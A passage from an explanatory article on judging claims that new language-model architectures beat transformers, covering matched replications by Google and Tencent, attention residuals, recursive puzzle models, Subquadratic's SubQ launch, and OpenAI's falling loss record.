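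Most changes didn't meaningfully improve the results. The successful ones tended to be small, such as a different activation function, or to make the model larger or slower. Other successful changes came from the same codebase that Google used for the tests, which suggests that a design's success can depend on details of the code around it. To rule out mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

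A shorter test could easily have missed the failure of transparent attention, which gives later layers a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs. After an eighth of the training, its loss was nearly the same as the baseline's (2.181 against 2.182). By the end, its loss was 2% higher, and it scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test, against the baseline's 71.7.

In the test, SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821, and a mixture-of-experts model reached 1.785. All three ideas later became common in models more than a thousand times as large, so a small matched test can pick out useful changes. But the test was not fully independent, because the 16 researchers who ran it included Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, and inventors of two other designs that did well.

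### Tencent's update in 2026

In May 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with newer designs and larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 19 modifications; the paper's count of 20 includes the unchanged baseline. Ten alter attention, three the feed-forward network, two the normalization, and four the residual connections that carry information from layer to layer. The researchers left out designs that replace the transformer, such as state-space models.

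Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens, which took 16 hours on eight AI chips. Tencent did not disclose who made the chips. Each model's arithmetic per training step was within 0.13% of the baseline's. The main score was average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks, including common-sense questions, reading comprehension and school-level science. Including the larger models described below, the study used roughly 16,000 chip-hours, or about $32,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

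Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, with a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Relative to that variation, six changes helped, six hurt, and seven made no detectable difference. After Bonferroni correction, five of the harmful changes and only two of the helpful ones remained significant.

One of the two is Softpick, which subtracts 1/n from each attention weight, where n is the number of tokens in view, and sets any negative result to zero. The model then ignores tokens with a below-average share of attention. The other is HybridNorm, which normalizes the signal before each attention layer but after each feed-forward network.

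Zhao and colleagues then trained versions of the baseline and 12 of the changed designs with about three billion parameters, using the same number of tokens and the same recipe. Each run took about three days on 16 chips. The table shows the change in average task score, in points, for eight of the designs.

| Change | At 1.2 billion parameters | At 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | +1.0 |
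| HybridNorm | +0.7 | Diverged with all three seeds |
| QK-Norm (rescales queries and keys) | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU (a different feed-forward function) | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Hyper-connections, simplified | −2.0 | Diverged |
| Attention residuals | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| Scalable softmax | −6.2 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

All three HybridNorm runs failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, soon after the learning rate peaked. The usual warning sign, growth in the size of the training updates, appeared only just before each failure. In tests at 1.2 billion parameters alone, HybridNorm would have ranked as one of the two best changes in the study.

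The seven other promising changes also beat the baseline at three billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared all seven with a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would have made every change look good. But the smallest gain was 0.9 points, more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion, so bad luck probably doesn't account for all of it. The order of the seven changed almost completely. Softpick fell from first place among all the designs to sixth, and the combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU rose from seventh to first. Tests at 1.2 billion parameters were therefore fairly good at identifying which changes help, but poor at ranking them.

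### Reading a noise floor based on three runs

Three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value. In a test that accounts for this uncertainty, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between HybridNorm's single run and the baseline runs about 11% of the time. HybridNorm's gain was therefore unproven even before the design failed at the larger size.

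The evidence for Softpick is better because Zhao and colleagues ran it with three seeds, and its lowest score (49.05) was above the baseline's highest (48.53). A test on those six runs gives a p-value of 0.53%, which is strong evidence for a single comparison but above the 0.26% threshold set by the Bonferroni correction. Softpick also showed a gain at three billion parameters, so a small real improvement is likely.

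Zhao and colleagues also describe their seeds in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, each seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training text, but according to an appendix, the text order is fixed. If the appendix is right, the noise floor leaves out one source of variation and is probably too low. This would not change the result for the worst designs. Sigmoid attention, for example, would still be 12 standard deviations below the baseline even if the noise were six times larger than measured.

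To check whether the chips had affected the results, Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on Nvidia A100s. The average task score differed by only 0.01 points, but the loss differed by 0.015. Since two copies of the same model differed this much, small gains in loss from single runs on different hardware are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Sigmoid attention and the cost of a shared recipe

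Softmax, the function that produces the weights in ordinary attention, can give a single token nearly all of the weight. Sigmoid attention calculates each weight separately. In Tencent's test its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, so a ranking by loss would have placed it close to the baseline, but it scored 16 points lower on the tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and often requires finding one earlier word, accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. That drop accounts for about 3.5 of the 16 points, so the model was worse at other tasks too.

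Zhao and colleagues at Tencent may have made the result worse by how they implemented the sigmoid. They divided each sigmoid weight by the input length, 1,024 tokens, so no token could receive a weight above about 0.001. The original proposal, by Jason Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple, shifts the scores before applying the sigmoid, which keeps the weights small at first but lets a weight grow close to 1 during training. The test shows that Tencent's version fails at looking things up, but it is weaker evidence about Apple's.

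The study's main weakness is that Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate, warmup and initialization for every design, in a recipe that suits an ordinary transformer. Some designs need different settings. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each layer's output by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, so the layers contribute almost nothing at first. Its inventors adjusted the training settings to suit that start. With Tencent's recipe it scored 0.9 points below the baseline, possibly because the run was too short for the layers to catch up. HybridNorm might likewise have trained successfully at three billion parameters with a lower peak learning rate.

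Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept the recipe fixed, since extra tuning for one design would give it an unfair advantage. Narang and colleagues made the same choice and argued that a useful change should work without delicate settings. To see how much tuning could help, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182.

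A fixed recipe can show whether an engineer can add a change to an existing training setup and expect a gain, but not how good the design could be. Tencent could have learned more with a modest amount of extra compute. Testing two more learning rates for each of the 19 changes and for the baseline would have taken 40 more runs at 1.2 billion parameters, or about 5,100 chip-hours. The researchers would then have needed to rerun each winning setting with new seeds, because picking the best of three equally good settings raises the expected score by about 0.85 standard deviations through luck alone.

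### Attention residuals and hyper-connections

Tencent's results conflict most sharply with the developers' own on two designs for passing information between layers. In an ordinary transformer, the signal passed between layers is a running total of every layer's output, all weighted equally. As the model gets deeper, each new output becomes a smaller part of the total, and later layers can't easily recover what an early layer contributed.

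Moonshot's attention residuals replace the usual sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted average. Each layer has a learned vector, called a pseudo-query. The model compares it with the normalized output of every earlier layer to get scores, which softmax turns into weights, as in ordinary attention. If v₀ is the token's initial representation and v₁, v₂, … are the earlier layers' outputs, the next layer receives α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where the α values are the weights. Another version uses fewer computing resources by grouping the layers into blocks and keeping one sum per block. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot chose this version for K3.

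Moonshot published the tests behind this choice in *Attention Residuals* (2026). It trained mixture-of-experts models of five sizes, with 194 to 528 million active parameters, using settings it had picked for the baseline. The block version's loss was 0.020 to 0.026 lower than the baseline's at all five sizes. At the largest size, it matched a baseline trained with 1.25 times as much compute. Its extra computation slows training by up to 4%, so the gain in chip time is a factor of about 1.2. Raschka describes the improvements as consistent but modest in an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*.

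Moonshot also trained two models of Kimi Linear's size on 1.4 trillion tokens each, one with ordinary connections and one with attention residuals. The model with attention residuals scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. Its largest gain, from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA Diamond, is only about 1.5 standard errors because the test has just 198 questions, so the 14 wins together are better evidence than that one result.

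In 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which keep several running totals instead of one. DeepSeek's stabilized version allows only mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to one. Such a matrix can move the signal between the totals but can't amplify it. Multiplying any number of these matrices gives another of the same kind, so the constraint holds however deep the model is. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses this version throughout its V4 series.

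Two other groups have tested attention residuals. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) used eight H100s to train dense transformers for 10,000 steps and measured perplexity. Luo had no institutional affiliation. In *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the social media company Xiaohongshu, trained mixture-of-experts models with 18 and 28 billion parameters. The table compares all four groups' results.

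| Group and models | Attention residuals | Hyper-connections |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, dense, 1.2 billion | 6.1 points lower on tasks | 2.0 points lower, simplified version |
| Tencent, dense, 3 billion | 6.7 points lower on tasks | Diverged, simplified version |
| Luo and colleagues, dense, 220 and 533 million | Perplexity 3.4% and 0.8% better | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues, dense, 1.04 and 7.6 billion | Perplexity 6.9% and 6.6% worse | Not tested |
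| Moonshot, mixture of experts, 194 to 528 million active | Lower loss at all five sizes | Lower loss at all five sizes, a constrained version |
| Moonshot, mixture of experts, 3 billion active | Better on 14 of 15 tasks | Not tested |
| Qin and colleagues, mixture of experts, 18 billion in total | Loss of 1.769 against 1.799 | Loss of 1.776 against 1.799, DeepSeek's version |

Qin and colleagues estimated that attention residuals were worth 1.35 times as much compute and DeepSeek's hyper-connections 1.30 times, compared with 1.58 times for their own design. Their results for the other two designs carry particular weight because they were promoting their own and had no reason to flatter the others. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the block version of attention residuals, although a developer's decision to adopt a design is weaker evidence than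 a matched pair.

### What separates the two sets of results

Size alone can't explain why attention residuals failed in Tencent's test. Moonshot reported gains with 194 million active parameters, far fewer than the 1.2 billion in Tencent's models. The two setups also differed in architecture, training text, code and input length (8,192 tokens in Moonshot's five-size test and 1,024 in Tencent's). All the clear gains at a billion or more active parameters came from mixture-of-experts models, and both groups that saw losses used dense ones.

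At least some of the losses come from differences in the code. Luo and colleagues wrote their own version, in which each layer attends to the running totals of earlier layers. Those totals overlap heavily, which makes them hard to distinguish. Moonshot's equation instead uses each layer's separate output, which is close to the improvement Luo and colleagues propose. Their improved version beat the baseline at every size they tested, including 7.6 billion parameters. Their study therefore supports Moonshot's idea more than it contradicts it, although their largest model was trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, less than one for every five parameters.

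Zhao and colleagues compared their code with Moonshot's equation line by line and ruled out a coding error, but their formula differs from Moonshot's in two ways. Moonshot starts the pseudo-queries at zero and calls this crucial, whereas Tencent started them at small random values. Tencent also divided the scores by the square root of the model's width, which makes them about 45 times smaller. Neither change easily explains a loss 13% above the baseline's. With scores that small, the weights start out nearly equal, and an equal-weight average followed by normalization gives each layer the same input as an ordinary running total. A more likely cause may be the one that affected Luo and colleagues. Tencent's appendix defines the averaged values only as "the output of layer i", which could mean that layer's separate contribution or the running total.

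The hyper-connections test is harder to interpret because it left out most of the design. Tencent's shared code didn't give the new component access to each layer's input, so Zhao and colleagues kept two running totals and omitted the mixing matrices. The model diverged at step 18,300. The instability at DeepSeek came from the matrices that Tencent omitted, so the cause here was probably different. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit appears only in very large models, and write that ByteDance, which invented the method, reported gains at 671 billion parameters and that DeepSeek-V3 used it. The last two claims appear to be mistaken, since ByteDance's published experiments used models of up to seven billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has ordinary residual connections.

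Two small experiments could settle part of the dispute. Running Moonshot's published code in Tencent's setup would take eight chips for 16 hours, and testing a small mixture-of-experts model in the same setup would show whether the experts matter. These runs couldn't show how much the designs help in models as large as the ones companies now use them in, because the problem that attention residuals address gets worse with depth. Kimi K3 has more than 90 layers, compared with 24 in Tencent's smaller model.

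Moonshot's own scaling fits show how hard it is to predict the gain at frontier scale from small runs. The fitted loss is 1.891 × C^(−0.057) for the baseline and 1.870 × C^(−0.058) for the block version, where C is training compute. At the largest size used for the fits, about 5 × 10^20 operations, the baseline needs 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the curves continued to 10^25 operations, that ratio would be about 1.5. But Moonshot rounded the exponents to three decimals, so the true difference between them could be between almost zero and 0.002. The ratio at 10^25 operations could therefore be between 1.25 and 1.8, even if the fits were perfect and nothing went wrong in the larger run.

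Only a matched pair of models close to that size would narrow the range. Moonshot has the compute to train one, but it has not published a version of K3 with ordinary residual connections. None of the other three groups has published anything near that size.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Outsiders can examine a small design much more thoroughly. In June 2025, the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recursive model with 27 million parameters. One of its two small transformer modules updates slowly and is meant to plan, while the other updates quickly and fills in details. Sapient reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Much larger language models had scored lower, and many people credited the result to the two-level design.

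ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published its own analysis of Sapient's model in August 2025. It first tested the model on puzzles it keeps private. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, lower than Sapient's figure but still remarkable for such a small model. ARC Prize then ran ablations, removing or replacing one part at a time and retraining.

The two-level structure mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size scored almost as well. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that Sapient's paper hardly discussed, in which the model drafts an answer, receives a training signal, and starts again from that draft, up to 16 times. Training with this loop roughly doubled the score, from 19% to 39%, while the recursion between the two modules added only about three points, from 35.7% to 39%.

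Two other parts of Sapient's method were unrelated to the architecture. Sapient trained on 1,000 variants of each puzzle, made by rotating it, reflecting it and swapping its colours, and ARC Prize found that 300 worked nearly as well. The model also learns a separate vector for each puzzle, so it has to train on a new puzzle's example pairs before it can attempt an answer. A language model can attempt a new puzzle without further training, so its scores are hard to compare with those of Sapient's model.

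In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal simplified the design further. The Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network with seven million parameters, about a quarter as many as Sapient's. It scored about 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and it solved 87% of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55% for Sapient's model. Splitting the network into two again lowered the Sudoku score to 82%. The score fell furthest, to 57%, when the model used Sapient's shortcut of computing the training signal through only the last step of the recursion. For Sudoku, recursion therefore mattered a great deal when the model was trained through all of its steps, while the two-network hierarchy didn't help.

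A later design, the Universal Reasoning Model, reached about 54% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025. It builds on the Universal Transformer, whose poor results Narang and colleagues could not fix by trying 25 configurations. They used language tasks and ARC-AGI-1 uses puzzles, so the results are compatible and show that a design can fail a fair replication in one setting and do well in another.

According to Sapient's instructions, a full training run on the ARC puzzles takes about a day on eight GPUs, which costs roughly $400 at $2 per GPU-hour. A small group can afford to remove ten parts of such a model one by one and retrain it each time. Doing the same with a model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about $220 million.

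## Claims that outsiders can check only in part

Outsiders can rarely take apart and retrain a new design used in a commercial language model. They may have only a product to query and a report that omits the method. They can then confirm some of the developer's claims, but often not that the design itself beats a transformer.

### What each check can reach

Anyone with an account can test a served model, which runs on the developer's machines and answers requests over the internet. The model's scores reflect its design, size, data and post-training together, so they show how good the product is but not why. Customers also see a price and a response time, but the developer's own costs may be quite different, since a company can sell below cost or put extra chips on long requests.

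Timing the core operation, usually attention, against a standard kernel on the same chip gives better evidence about running time, but only for that part of the model. Suppose attention takes 98% of a full-attention model's time at some input length, and a new routine is 56 times as fast. The whole model then runs only about 27 times as fast, because the other operations, which took 2% of the original time, take as long as before.

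With open weights, outsiders can run the whole model on their own chips, measure its memory use and calculate its loss on any text they choose, but they can't tell from the weights how much compute the developer spent to reach that loss. Removing components and retraining, as ARC Prize did with Sapient's model, shows which part of a design produces a result. It doesn't show whether the design beats a well-tuned rival, which outsiders can test by retraining both under matched conditions.

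| Check | Loss for the same compute | Task scores | Running cost | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a served model | No | For the product as a whole | Price and speed only | Yes |
| Timing the core operation | No | No | For that operation | Cost only |
| Inspecting open weights | Loss, but not the compute behind it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing components | Which part lowers it | Which part raises them | Which part saves compute | Which part helps |
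| Matched retraining | Yes | Yes, with equal post-training | Yes | Yes, at lengths the baseline can handle |

### SubQ's launch and the first outside test

Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, announced its language model SubQ on 5 May 2026, along with $29 million of seed funding. In *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026) called it the first fully subquadratic language model, meaning that its compute grows more slowly than the square of the input length. The company told SiliconANGLE (2026) that SubQ was more than 50 times faster and cheaper than leading models at a million tokens. It also said that SubQ needed almost 1,000 times less compute at 12 million tokens.

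Outsiders could check almost none of this. Subquadratic offered only early access and promised a model card later in *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), which introduced the attention method. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* includes an engineer's remark on X that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", a reference to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud case. The article also reports that Subquadratic brought in Appen, which evaluates other companies' models.

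Appen published its first results six days after the launch. *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) compared SubQ's attention routine, SSA, with FlashAttention-2, a standard kernel for full attention, on an Nvidia B200. When the input grew eightfold, from 128K to a million tokens, full attention took 66.6 times as long and SSA 7.95 times as long. At a million tokens, SSA took 381 milliseconds and full attention took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long. This is strong evidence that SSA's running time grows in proportion to input length, at least up to a million tokens.

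Appen counted 62.8 times fewer operations for SSA at a million tokens, but did not time anything at 12 million. If that ratio keeps growing in proportion to length, it reaches about 750 at 12 million. Subquadratic's later technical report says that SSA attends to 0.13% of token pairs at 12 million tokens, a roughly 770-fold reduction. Rounding either figure to "almost 1,000" is generous.

The May test also scored the served model, which got 95.6% on RULER, a set of 13 long-input tasks, at 128K tokens. On a retrieval task, its accuracy fell from 96% with two keys to 83% with four and 68% with eight. The model scored 86.2% on MRCR, which asks for eight targets at once in inputs of 512K to a million tokens. It also fixed 81.8% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified.

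Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh state that Appen had access only to Subquadratic's API and received no weights. Appen could measure the task scores through the API, but an API normally returns only a model's answers, so it's unclear how Appen profiled a single attention routine on a B200. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the timing set-up Appen controlled.

### What the June report added

On 16 June, Subquadratic published results for a second version, along with another Appen test. The new material explains more about how the company made the model than about how its attention works. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues write in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that the company started with another developer's open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, replaced full attention with SSA, and extended the input limit from 262K to two million tokens in stages. Subquadratic's *Introducing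 SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports that the further pretraining used roughly a trillion tokens. The technical report treats the mechanism of SSA as "outside the scope", so nobody else can build it from the description.

The conversion makes the quality scores hard to interpret. The model scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 89.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but much of that ability may come from the donor model's original training with full attention. Subquadratic compares the scores with those of six OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not with the donor's. Running the donor on the same tests would cost very little and would show whether the conversion lowered the scores.

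The model's retrieval scores at six and 12 million tokens also call for caution. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026), in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test*, gave the model 50 long texts at each length, each with one planted fact. It found the fact every time at one and two million tokens and 98% of the time at six and 12 million. They attribute these last two scores to a "nano variant", while the technical report lists all four under the Small model. A score of 49 out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

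The 89.7% LiveCodeBench score is a pass@4 figure, so a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts works. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt would score about 94%. The rivals' scores in Subquadratic's comparison use the same measure (92% for GPT-5.5), but readers can't compare the 89.7% with an ordinary one-attempt score.

Ramirez and colleagues found that further pretraining on long texts was the most consistent predictor of better retrieval. They acknowledge that the largest gap is not having applied the same training to a different architecture. Another attention design might have done as well with the same trillion tokens. Training a rival model with ten billion active parameters on those tokens would cost about $130,000 at the H800 price used earlier, if its attention also required little compute. Full attention at a million tokens would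 cost far more, so the natural comparison is another sparse design, or full attention at shorter lengths.

Subquadratic calculated how many operations SSA and DeepSeek's sparse attention need. DeepSeek's design uses an indexer to score tokens, and the indexer's work grows with the square of the input length. By Subquadratic's count, DeepSeek's design needs 17 times as many operations as SSA at a million tokens and 191 times as many at 12 million. However, the figures for SSA are identical to those for DeepSeek's main attention alone at every length. The comparison therefore counts no operations for SSA's own selection step, or too few to show.

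Subquadratic has not disclosed the selection step, which its co-founder Whedon calls the "secret sauce" in The Next Web's article. If the routine that Appen timed included it, the step can't be very slow below a million tokens. Even so, the 191-fold figure is a calculation about an operation that outsiders have not seen.

Timing can also expose errors in published counts. Ramirez and colleagues list 252 quadrillion operations for one full-attention layer at a million tokens, and they report that an H100 ran such a layer in 54.2 seconds. That would require 4.7 quadrillion operations a second, nearly five times the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision. Appen's count of 9.1 quadrillion fits the timing. The count from Ramirez and colleagues is about 28 times as high, so it probably covers a whole model instead of one layer. The claimed 64.5-fold reduction is a ratio, so it hardly changes if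 both counts behind it contain the same factor.

The report also gives reason to trust one of the May scores less. Ramirez and colleagues found that the model versions with the best MRCR scores were often not the best at reasoning over code or contracts, and that pushing MRCR higher sometimes made the model worse. They came to rely on RULER instead. An outside firm that runs the tests a client has asked about will mostly find what the client already knows, though a developer that chooses its tests after seeing such results isn't necessarily doing anything wrong.

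By late June, outsiders had good evidence for the speed of one attention layer up to a million tokens, and evidence from a commissioned tester for retrieval and coding scores. They had no measurement of loss at equal training compute and no comparison with the donor or with a full-attention version trained in the same way. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a fair reading when he told The Next Web that Subquadratic might have built something useful but that the public evidence didn't justify its claim to have solved the quadratic bottleneck.

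### Public access in December

Very few people could try SubQ in the summer. When The Next Web's article appeared, tens of thousands had joined the waiting list and only a handful had access. Subquadratic's first widely available products were Snap models, released from October, which choose among fixed options instead of writing text. The company's *SubQ Snap 1.2* shows the model tied with two others for first place on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index scores decisions about things like résumés and invoices, so it doesn't measure what SSA contributes.

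Subquadratic opened its long-input language model to the public on 2 December 2026. The new version, Savant, accepts four million tokens instead of the 12 million announced in May. Dotson (2026) reports in SiliconANGLE that Whedon attributed the lower limit to customers needing time to get used to such long inputs. According to Whedon, businesses usually limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even with models that accept a million. At 128K tokens, the June model's attention needed one-eighth as many operations as full attention, a much smaller saving than the one in the headlines.

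Subquadratic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Savant, compared with $2.00 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and $0.20 for OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the company's own scores:

| Test | Savant | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over several documents) | 84.5 | 84.2 | 82.2 |
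| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.4 | 66.6 | 71.0 |
| Fin-RATE (financial tasks, 600 samples) | 52.2 | 46.4 | 64.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.4 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| RULER at 4 million tokens | 92.6 | No score | No score |

Savant looks roughly as capable as Luna at half the input price, and it has a much longer input limit. The last row includes no competing model, so it supports the claim that Savant can use very long inputs, but not that it does so better than another design would.

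Public access lets anyone repeat the lowest of the five checks by sending inputs of increasing length and timing the first token. Subquadratic reports 10.28 seconds at a million tokens and 45.00 seconds at four million, a 4.4-fold increase for four times the input. If computation grew with the square of the length, the increase would be closer to sixteenfold, unless the company assigned more chips to longer requests. Testers could also try Savant on questions that combine many facts far apart in the input, where MiniMax's linear-attention hybrid fell short.

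### How a missing check changes the odds

Suppose a developer reports that its new design beats a transformer, and nobody has checked the baseline. How likely is the gain to be real? It depends on three numbers. Let π be the share of proposed designs that really are better, power the chance that a test detects a real gain, and α the false-positive rate, meaning the chance that a design with no gain appears to win. The probability that a reported gain is real, called the positive predictive value, is

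PPV = π × power ÷ (π × power + α × (1 − π))

If 10 of 100 proposed designs are better (π = 0.1) and the tests have a power of 0.8, the tests find 8 of the 10 on average. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, they also pass 4.5 of the other 90, so the probability that a reported gain is real is 8 ÷ 12.5, or 0.64. An untuned baseline raises the false-positive rate. If the rate rises to 0.3, 27 useless designs pass, and the probability falls to 8 ÷ 35, or 0.23.

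If a group that tunes the baseline properly runs one sound replication and it succeeds, the probability that the design is useful rises from 0.23 to about 0.83, using 0.23 as the new π in the formula and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If the replication fails, the probability drops to about 0.06. A second test that copies the untuned baseline would add very little evidence, because most of the useless designs that won the first time would win again.

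These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured π for new architectures, although 0.1 is close to the share of changes (two of 19) that stayed significant in Tencent's matched retraining. The result is also sensitive to π. If half of all proposed designs were good, the probability would be 0.73 even with the untuned baseline.

By the same reasoning, Appen's tests are strong evidence for one claim about SubQ and little evidence for another. A routine whose compute grew with the square of the input length would have almost no chance of producing the timings that Appen measured, so linear growth up to a million tokens is close to certain if the set-up was sound. But a converted model could score 89.7% on LiveCodeBench whether SSA learns better or worse than full attention, because the donor may have supplied the skill. Since the score is about equally likely in both cases, it barely changes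 the probability that SSA learns better.

### Good designs that fail a small test

The opposite error is to reject a good design because researchers tried it only in small models. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts model has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. With an excess-loss exponent of 0.10, these gains lower the excess loss by about 1% and 13%, respectively.

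If random seeds move the excess loss by 0.5%, as in the earlier cost example, one pair of runs at 10^20 operations would detect the 1% improvement only about 27% of the time. A company that tried 20 such designs once each would therefore reject about 15 of them. Running each design and the baseline four times would raise the detection rate to about 77%, at a trivial cost for a large developer.

More small runs don't help if a design starts out behind, as the hypothetical design B does. Failing a test with a power of 0.8 lowers the probability that a design is good from 10% to about 2%. If the test can't detect the design's advantage at all, a failure leaves the probability at about 10%. So failure in a small test is strong evidence only against designs whose advantage should already be visible at that size. Companies and universities rarely publish the designs they drop, so outsiders can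 count the false alarms among published designs but not the good designs that were dropped.

### Falling loss at OpenAI

The leading laboratories disclose less about their methods than Subquadratic does, and outsiders should hold their reported gains to the same standard. OpenAI's loss record from November 2026 covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki says the company thought hard before publishing it because the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted lines to these figures, and in those lines loss falls about seven times faster after February 2026 than before.

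Neither publication identifies which changes to the models caused the drop, and outsiders cannot find out from any of the five checks. OpenAI measured the loss of its base models on a sample of its private code, and those models are not available to the public. Customers can test only the finished products, after post-training has changed them.

Part of the pattern might be a measurement problem. thezvi notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. thezvi also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts that it is. OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If one tokenizer cuts a text into 300 tokens and another cuts it into 270, an equally good model has a loss of 0.90 per token with the first and 1.00 with the second. A switch like this in 2024 could have hidden some progress then, but it wouldn't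 explain a sharp fall two years later.

If the drop is real, it need not come from a new architecture. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used compute it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. It fits the timing well, but does not show how much of the backlog was architectural.

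Better training data is another candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would not be a fair measure when the training text varies. With 10^19 operations, newer data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The recipes include optimizers, learning-rate schedules and other settings as well as architecture.

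Patel and Han used runs a million times smaller than 10^25 operations, so they would have missed most of the benefit of any design whose advantage grows with scale. Their result shows that outsiders can't assume a better loss means a better architecture, but it doesn't show how much of OpenAI's improvement came from architecture. The same question applies to Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published in reply to Pachocki's.

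### What evaluators with inside access could verify

An outside evaluator working inside a company could answer some of these questions cheaply. To check the loss record, the evaluator would run the saved base models on fresh text and report the loss per character, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. Scoring ten million tokens with a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, or less than $5 of compute at the earlier price. The evaluator would also need to search the training data for the test text, because a model trained on that text will score too well.

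To find the cause, the evaluator needs records of past experiments. The useful records are the matched pairs of runs that led the company to adopt each change, the number of random seeds, the number of learning rates tried for the baseline and for the new design, and the failed runs. These would show whether the company's false-positive rate in the formula is nearer 0.05 or 0.3. The evaluator could then pick one important change and ask the company to train the pair again. At 10^23 operations, both runs together would cost about $450,000, a small sum for a company whose research compute would cover hundreds of much larger runs a year.

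Some evaluators already have similar access, though for other purposes. When METR tested GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A company's answers are weaker evidence than records the evaluator reads directly, but they put a specific statement on record that later evidence could contradict.

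METR's 2026 assessment at Anthropic went further, but the company redacted it heavily, which shows how much of such work the public may never see. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Similar terms would suit a check of an architecture. Without describing the design, an evaluator could publish the size of a gain, the training compute at which the company measured it, and whether the baseline received equal tuning. Readers would then know whether the company had run a matched test and at what scale. They would still have to trust the evaluator, and other developers could not repeat the test without knowing the design.

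## How to test an architecture with less compute

The two runs of 10^25 operations account for most of the illustrative ladder's cost, so a test that outsiders can afford to repeat has to replace them with smaller experiments that lead to the same conclusion. Researchers have several ways of trying this and have checked some of them against runs of 10^23 operations or more.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

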